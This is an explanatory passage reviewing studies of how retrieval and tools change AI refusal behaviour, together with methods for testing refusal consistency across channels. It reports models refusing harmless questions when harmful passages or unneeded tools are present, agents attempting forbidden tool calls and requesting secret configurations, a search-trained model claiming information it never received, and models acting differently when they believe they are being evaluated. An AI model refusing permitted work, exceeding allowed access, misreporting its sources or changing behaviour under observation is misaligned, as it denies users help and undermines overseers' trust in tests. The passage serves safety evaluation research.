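Llama Guard did much better when it saw the request and the page together, catching 86.1% of harmful pairs and wrongly flagging none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, it caught only 35.0%. Letting some of those pairs through may be correct, since summarising a page is often permitted, but the researchers treat the drop as a weakness because it lets risky pages through. The result suggests that most of the useful evidence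 is in the request, which a developer can check before fetching anything.

### Filtering answers and blocking actions

Output filters can catch harmful answers even when the model doesn't refuse. When Nawal and colleagues applied Llama Guard to finished answers, harmful answers remained in 5.1% of cases with retrieval and 3.6% without. This narrowed the gap from 18.4 percentage points in the main test to 1.5. Adding DEFER narrowed it to 0.7.

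The filter removed nearly nine-tenths of harmful answers both with and without retrieval. Nawal and colleagues emphasise that the harmful rate after filtering was still 42% higher with retrieval than without it, which is correct but makes the filter sound less effective than it was. The drawback is a false-alarm rate of 21–25%. The test used harmful requests, so these false alarms were probably safe answers to them, such as refusals or cautious explanations. The rate doesn't show how often the filter would block an answer to an ordinary question.

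An output filter can't reverse a payment or restore a deleted file, so agents also need a check before the tool runs. In one version of their test, Cartagena and Teixeira used software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed recognisable personal data from what the tools returned. Under a neutral prompt, leaks of planted data fell in all six models. The smallest drop was 6 percentage points, for Claude, and the largest was 31, for GLM-4.7.

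The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Cartagena and Teixeira describe this as no detectable deterrent effect, but their design made such an effect almost impossible to find. They didn't give the models the rules, so a model had no information about them until the software rejected its first forbidden call, which already counted as a failure. To measure deterrence, they would have had to state the rules in advance or count attempts after the first rejection.

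It still matters that models keep attempting these calls, because if a developer forgets to write a rule, or writes it too narrowly, nothing stops the model from making the call. Rules that examine one call at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several innocent-looking calls. They work much better for actions with clear limits, such as opening a patient's record, than for a request to summarise ten web pages, where the harm may come from combining the facts.

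Blocking forbidden calls would have affected a small share of legitimate work. Models made a forbidden call in 3.8% of the runs with legitimate requests, and DeepSeek did so in 14.2%. Not all of these blocks would have hurt the user. In one run, DeepSeek found the setting it was asked to check, then requested the system's entire configuration. Blocking that second call would have protected the secrets in the configuration without affecting the task.

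### When context causes wrongful refusal

Retrieved text can also make a model too strict. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) paired harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. For example, a question about how doctors assess chest pain might come with two ordinary medical passages and one about a fake medical certificate.

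Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. In the researchers' breakdown for a Llama model, refusals were uncommon when all the passages were harmless and rose steeply as more of them were harmful. The model refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law, all subjects people often have good reasons to ask about.

Models may have refused some of these questions because they lacked information, since the prompt told them to use only the passages, and harmful passages may not have answered a harmless question. Even so, the result suggests that retrieval doesn't only make models more lenient. An and colleagues found that documents made Llama-3-8B answer more harmful questions, and here harmful documents made a closely related model refuse harmless ones. Retrieval may be making these models worse at telling harmful questions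 from harmless ones. If so, a remedy that only makes them stricter would cause more wrongful refusals.

Maskey and colleagues reduced wrongful refusals by steering each model's activations as it wrote, away from their average for harmless questions it refused and towards their average for harmless questions it answered. Llama's wrongful refusals fell to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. The researchers say the models still refuse harmful questions, but their table of results covers only harmless ones. They also chose the settings that produced the most direct answers, so they could have selected one that made the model answer harmful questions too.

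A tool can have a similar effect even if the model never uses it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (September 2026) asked six models 500 easy questions with and without a related tool that couldn't help. For example, they might ask what a weather instrument is called and provide a tool that only looks up current weather. Average accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available.

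Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell furthest, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. In one example, it correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss.

The researchers then told the model, in a short added instruction, that tools are optional and don't restrict its general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are for separate questions that did need the tool.

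| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool | Unneeded tool, with instruction | Needed tool | Needed tool, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
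| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 83.6 | 35.0 | 87.2 |

The instruction recovered most of the lost answers. On questions where the tool is needed, average performance rose from about 80% to 88% because Flash-Lite and Llama improved so much, although four other models got slightly to moderately worse. Paturi and colleagues nonetheless describe the instruction's drawback as worse performance on these questions.

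These figures count correct answers, so not every loss is a refusal. Llama called the unneeded tool 76% of the time, which probably caused many of its failures. The refusals that did occur can make a model look safer than it is, as refusals for lack of information do. A weather assistant, for example, might refuse a dangerous question only because it isn't about the weather. An instruction that removes this limit could therefore lower measured safety, but Paturi and colleagues did not test it on harmful requests.

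### When the search tool declines

A search tool normally returns its best matches even when none of them answers the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, October 2026) tested what happens when the tool instead reports finding nothing reliable. The researchers took 557 factual questions, removed the Wikipedia passages that answered them, and counted how often agents said they didn't know.

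Two Qwen3 models admitted this 23% of the time on average with the ordinary search tool, and 97% of the time when the tool declined. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 28% to 57%, and to 81% when the tool's message also suggested answering "unknown". The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They mostly answered from memory instead, and were right 39% of the time and wrong or evasive 43% of the time. A system prompt instruction worked better for these two, but it raised their rate only to 17.3%.

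Search-R1, a model trained to search, almost never admitted ignorance. After the tool declined, it searched more and often claimed to have found information it had never received. Its training had rewarded correct answers but not answers of "unknown".

Most of these tests gave the tool exact information about which questions had lost their answers, which a real search engine wouldn't have. A simple detector based on search scores declined at least once on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 37% in the other. A language model acting as a judge did so on 61% and 71%, but it also declined on 28% and 36% of the questions that did have an answer.

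The study provides little direct evidence about harmful requests, because all its questions were harmless and the tool declined only for lack of information. Answering a trivia question from memory breaks no rule, and a user may prefer it to "I don't know". A message that the tool found nothing reliable also gives the model no reason to think the request is forbidden. Sonnet and Opus might behave quite differently if the tool returned a message that a search was against policy.

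The result shows that some capable models don't stop when a search fails. If a search tool blocks a forbidden query, the model may still try to answer from memory. That could be safer than answering from a page, since most models refuse more often without documents. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that merely having tools available weakens refusal, so after a blocked search the model may still refuse less often than it would in ordinary chat. If the model already knows enough to help, blocking the search isn't sufficient, and the model must also refuse to answer.

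## How should consistency across channels be tested?

A developer who adds one of these remedies needs to know whether the model now refuses the same requests with and without retrieval. To find out, the developer can put every request through each channel and compare the results request by request. Comparing refusal rates from two separate studies won't answer the question, because the studies probably used different requests, prompts and judges.

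### Labelling the requests

Before running the test, the tester should write down what the policy requires for each request in each channel. The policy may forbid a request everywhere, allow it everywhere, or allow it only when the user supplies the text, as with translating a threatening message. Two people should label the requests independently and set aside any they can't agree on. The tester should calculate the refusal gap using only requests that the policy forbids in both channels. Where the policy treats the channels differently, the tester should check separately whether the model follows the policy.

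*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows why the labels matter. The researchers gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Each set varies the risk of the same task by using an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. The researchers describe the prompts as legitimate research but still treat refusing the riskiest ones as good judgement. A developer whose policy allows such research would rank the models differently.

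### Changing one thing at a time

Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to harmless requests that sounded sensitive, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%. The text of each request was identical with and without the image, and the researchers ran both versions in the same batch so that changes in the hosted model over time couldn't affect the comparison.

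They also ruled out length as the cause in an open Qwen model. The model refused 47–54% of the requests when they came with harmless filler text as long as the image, compared with 54% for the plain text and 73–86% with blank images. In a Gemini model with no image attached, adding a system message to respond to the text of the request raised refusals by 10 points. A tester therefore can't assume that an instruction is neutral, and should use the same one in every version.

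A retrieval test could add one element at a time in a similar way.

| Version | What the model receives | What the comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The request alone | – |
| Filler | Harmless text on another subject | Length |
| Related page | A page of the same length on the subject, without the answer | Relevance |
| Answer page | A page of the same length with the answer | Supply of the answer |
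| Tool format | The same page, laid out as a tool result | Formatting |
| Fetched page | The same page, which the model fetches itself | Making the call |
| Live search | Whatever the model finds | Queries and search ranking |

The shared instruction has to be true in every version. One example is "Reference material may accompany the request." The request should also come last in every version, so the software would have to repeat it after a fetched page.

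Nawal and colleagues included the formatting step in their AgentREVEAL experiments. In eight of nine models, fetching a page still produced more harmful answers than pasting it in formatted as a tool result, so formatting alone didn't explain the difference. They also wrote their own software to run the agents, because ready-made toolkits can insert extra instructions that would differ between versions.

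### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 requests that the policy forbids in both channels, and runs each one once from memory and once with retrieval.

| | Refused with retrieval | Not refused with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused from memory | 140 | 44 | 184 |
| Not refused from memory | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The main measures are:

refusal rate from memory = 184 / 200 = 92%

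refusal rate with retrieval = 146 / 200 = 73%

conditional failure rate = 44 / 184 = 23.9%

The refusal rates of 92% and 73% differ by 19 percentage points, but you can't tell from them how many requests changed. The model could have lost 38 refusals and gained none, or lost 54 and gained 16. The conditional failure rate, meaning the share of initial refusals that were lost, would be 20.7% in the first case and 29.3% in the second.

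The conditional failure rate has its own weakness, because it leaves out every request that the model failed to refuse from memory. A model that refused only 46 of the 200 requests from memory, and then failed to refuse 11 of those 46 with retrieval, would also score 23.9%, even though it would be far more dangerous in both channels.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 50 requests whose result changed. If retrieval had no effect, we would expect about 25 to change in each direction. With *b* for refusals lost and *c* for refusals gained, the statistic is:

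χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (44 − 6)² / (44 + 6) = 28.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a value this high less than once in a million. An exact version of the test is safer when few requests change, and Zhang and colleagues used it.

A high test statistic is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may still be small. With 20,000 requests, losing 110 refusals and gaining 60 would give a statistic of 14.7, although the gap in refusal rates would be only a quarter of a percentage point. The tester should therefore report the gap with an interval. In the earlier example, the 95% interval runs from about 13 to 25 percentage points, and halving its width would take about 800 requests.

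The test should also be two-sided, because retrieval can make a model either more lenient or stricter. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) uses a one-sided version, which suits its question of whether adding a claim of legal authority makes models refuse more.

McNemar's test also assumes that the requests are independent. If the 200 requests were 50 requests in four wordings each, outcomes for related wordings would tend to change together, and the result would look more certain than it is. *Behavior Beyond Text* deals with this problem by resampling whole groups of related prompts to calculate its intervals.

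### Repeating the runs

A model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on the next. Suppose retrieval had no effect and the model had a 92% chance of refusing every request on every run. In the retrieval run, it would still answer about 8% of the requests it had refused from memory, which would count as a conditional failure rate of 8%. McNemar's test would usually show no significant difference, because about as many requests would change from answered to refused.

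Running the memory version twice would show how often refusals disappear through randomness alone. If 9 of the 184 refusals disappeared in the second run, that rate would be about 5%, and most of the 23.9% would be due to retrieval.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this randomness in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The label (refusal, partial help or compliance) varied between runs for 18–28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, 5–12% of the labels changed over five runs, though some of those changes came from the judge.

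For Llama-3.1-8B, a single run matched the most common result 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest setting. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These run counts are a reasonable starting point for testing answers from memory, but a search agent may need more runs because its queries and the pages it retrieves can also vary.

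An example in the bank-transfer study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley also suggests that setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output. Given the same prompt, the model first tried to transfer $1,000 when the software allowed violations and $2,000 when it blocked them. The two versions should have been identical until that first attempt, so something other than the blocking must have differed.

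Repeating the same requests doesn't replace testing more of them. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration three times and counted the runs separately, which made their results look more certain than they were. When they kept one randomly chosen run from each set of three, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant. Averaging each request's runs before comparing channels would avoid this problem.

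### Adding permitted requests

A model that refuses everything would have a conditional failure rate of zero. Suppose the tester adds 200 permitted requests to detect such a model, and also tries a strict safety instruction with retrieval.

| Version | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 92% | 5% | 87 points |
| Retrieval | 73% | 4% | 69 points |
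| Retrieval with the strict instruction | 96% | 60% | 36 points |

With the strict instruction, the model refuses every forbidden request, but it also refuses most permitted ones and is worse at telling the two apart than it was without the instruction. A test that included only forbidden requests would not reveal these problems.

Weidener and colleagues used a measure of this kind, called Youden's J. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing the riskiest prompts from the harmless ones, scoring 0.787 out of 1, although it ranked seventh by how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. The measure treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a developer may reasonably accept many wrongful refusals about weapons to prevent one harmful answer. Publishing the refusal rates for both the riskiest and the harmless prompts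 lets readers apply their own weights.

The permitted requests need to be close to the boundary of what the model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of plainly neutral requests with or without the blank image, so a test with only those would have found no effect. The permitted requests should also cover many subjects. Zhang and colleagues first took 100 borderline requests from the top of a file, then discovered that the file was sorted by category and their sample covered only deception and harassment. They repeated the test with 30 requests from each of ten categories.

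The test should include some permitted requests that the model can't complete without the tool. Otherwise, a model that never uses tools will appear to have good judgement.

### What to score

The tester should score the search query, the tool call and the final answer separately, and distinguish attempted tool calls from completed ones. Fixed rules can score most calls, but they make mistakes. The rules in *Behavior Beyond Text* flagged 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

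Testers should grade answers with more than two labels. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still gave some help with the riskiest prompts. On a five-point scale with a cutoff of 3 for harmful answers, a model could move from complete refusals to cautious partial answers without changing the share of its answers counted as harmful. Testers should choose the cutoff in advance and publish the number of answers at every score.

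Measuring how much help the answer adds is harder. Suppose an answer contains ten accurate details that the policy forbids. Six are on the retrieved page, and the model would have given five from memory if it hadn't refused. Three of these overlap, so the page and memory together account for 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 details. The other two are new, perhaps because the model worked them out by combining facts.

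How many of the ten count as added help depends on the comparison:

- If the user pasted in the page, the model added the four details that were not on it.
- If the model found the page itself, the user may have had none of the details, so all ten could count.
- If the question is what retrieval added to the model's own knowledge, the answer is the five details it would not have given from memory.

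The last comparison usually requires a version of the model with its refusals removed, which outsiders can't make for a commercial model. If the removal is incomplete, the tester will underestimate what the model could produce from memory and overestimate what retrieval added.

Counting details also requires checking that they are correct, because a confident but wrong procedure may be of little use. *RAG-Safety-Bench* had a judge compare each answer with a reference answer. The judge's labels matched those of two human annotators 95–96% of the time, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.92. The study's harm judges agreed with one another much less. Judging whether an answer contains a particular fact seems easier than judging whether it is harmful.

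### Refusals that have nothing to do with safety

*RAG-Safety-Bench* used another judge to sort 4,065 apparent refusals into safety refusals, refusals for lack of information, and others. On a sample of 100, the judge agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92% of the time.

In nearly all the disagreements, the annotators thought the model hadn't refused. For example, it might say it had no access to specific documents, offer general insights instead, and then answer the question. The judge took the opening sentence as a refusal for lack of information. Such openings are probably more common when the prompt mentions documents, so this mistake could make a model look safer with retrieval than it is.

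Some answers, including one from Gemma-3-12B, gave two reasons for refusing: the documents lacked the information, and discussing the topic was against ethical guidelines. The judge could label only one reason per answer, so a better scheme would let it record both. The tester can also repeat the request with a page that contains the answer. If the model then complies, its earlier refusal offered little protection.

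A model with poor language skills can also appear safe. In their October 2026 study of request languages, Nawal and colleagues audited answers that their main judge had scored as harmless. The requests were in English, but the model had to answer in the language of the retrieved page, which was not English. The table shows the percentage of these answers that the audit put in each category.

| Models | Type of answer | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili |
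|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | Genuine refusal | 50.5 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 25.0 |
| | Blamed the language | 8.4 | 25.7 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| | Unusable answer | 28.4 | 39.0 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| | Some harmful help | 12.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Four commercial models | Genuine refusal | 76.6 | 77.9 | 81.3 | 90.9 |
| | Blamed the language | 5.8 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| | Unusable answer | 11.7 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
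| | Some harmful help | 5.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

For the small models, fewer than one in ten of the harmless-looking Igbo answers were real refusals. Most of these answers would stop being harmless if the models' Igbo improved. Commercial models mostly refused, so the problem is much smaller for them.

The "unusable" category is somewhat too broad because it includes vague general answers, which a model might give to avoid helping. Excluding those answers lowers the share of the small models' Chinese and Hindi answers that were unusable or blamed the language from 51.5% to 34.5%. The audit also relied on an automated judge whose labels nobody checked by hand. Asking the model separately to summarise each request, as Nawal and colleagues did, gives some independent evidence of whether it understood.

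### Checking the judge

Judges can flag similar percentages of answers as harmful and still disagree about which answers are harmful. The table shows the percentage of answers that each of the three harm judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* flagged, averaged over all models and document conditions.

| Subject | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
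| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |

ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud, probably because none of its four policies specifically covers it. The study counted an answer as harmful if at least two of its three judges flagged it, so for fraud LlamaGuard and WildGuard nearly always had to agree, and the majority vote didn't help much.

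If a judge makes the same mistakes in both channels, the measured gap between them may still be roughly right. A judge that is more lenient in one channel is a greater danger, for example because an answer with citations looks educational. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each channel without knowing the channel or the judge's verdict.

Existing checks of the judges vary in quality. In the AgentREVEAL study, two people rescored 400 answers, and the judge agreed with them (kappa 0.74) almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.79). *Behavior Beyond Text* reports 97.4% agreement on refusals, but this is between two Claude models, which could make the same mistakes.

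Cartagena and Teixeira compared their phrase-matching rules for text safety with GPT-5.2's judgements, and the two agreed 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the rules had missed a response that GPT-5.2 considered safe. The rules therefore probably undercounted contradictions between a model's words and its tool calls.

### Saved pages, live search and filters

Saved pages allow a fair comparison because every model reads the same text. But they can't show how often a model would have found those pages, or whether the search engine would have blocked them. A live test can show both, although its results may change when the search index or a website changes.

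A tester can save every page the model retrieves in a live search, then give the same pages to the model directly. If the model answers a request in both cases but refuses it when working from memory, the pages are a likely cause. If it answers only during the live search, the cause may be the tool call or the search process. The tests from memory should run at the same time as the live ones, since a company can update a hosted model without notice.

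A developer can test each channel with a product's filters on and off, but an outsider usually can't. Zhang and colleagues partly solved this for Gemma 3 12B, an open model, by sending the same requests to a commercial host and to their own server. Refusal rates differed by no more than three percentage points, so the host's software probably wasn't affecting them.

Without such a comparison, it is difficult to tell whether the model or the system around it refused. Weidener and colleagues suspect that many refusals by Anthropic's models came from the company's wider system rather than the models' own reasoning, noting that 99.8% of these refusals had the same label, "safety policy". But a model that refuses for safety reasons would also get that label, so it is weak evidence of a filter. If the source of a refusal is unclear, the tester should describe it as the product's behaviour, not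 the model's.

### When the model suspects a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four open models that their conversation was a formal safety evaluation. Across English and five Indian languages, refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 13.8 percentage points, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Subtler wording also had an effect, with models refusing 4.6 points more often when a note said that a safety team would review the logs than when it said only that the company kept logs to improve its service.

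Telling a model that it is being tested is different from letting it work that out for itself. The models also had at most 72 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning. Garg and colleagues cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that evaluation awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour, so the size of the problem is still uncertain.

Models may behave differently when a setting looks like a test, which can distort the comparison if one channel looks more artificial than the other. A mock website with obviously fake records might make an agent more cautious, so the test would understate the refusal gap. A blunt harmful question in an otherwise empty chat might also look like a test, which would exaggerate the gap. Testers can reduce the risk by using realistic tools and data, and by keeping words like "safety" and "evaluation" out of file names and system prompts.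 They can also add the same notice to both channels, telling the model that it is being tested. If the gap then changes a great deal, the original result may depend on how much each channel looked like a test.

### What to report

A published test should include at least:

- the exact model version, dates, temperature, system prompt and tools, and whether the tester used an app, a developer interface or a private server
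- the policy label for each group of requests in each channel, and how many requests the labellers disagreed about
- the source of the pages, whether they were saved or live, and whether they contained the answer
- all four counts from the table of paired results, along with the refusal rates, the conditional failure rate and an interval for the gap
- the number of runs per request, and how often results changed when the tester repeated the same version
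- results for permitted requests, including some that are borderline and some that need the tool
- separate scores for queries, attempted and completed tool calls, and answers, with partial help shown separately
- the number of safety refusals, refusals for lack of information, and empty or unusable answers
- the judge's instructions, and its agreement with people in each channel and language
- any filters that were active, and any signs that the model suspected a test
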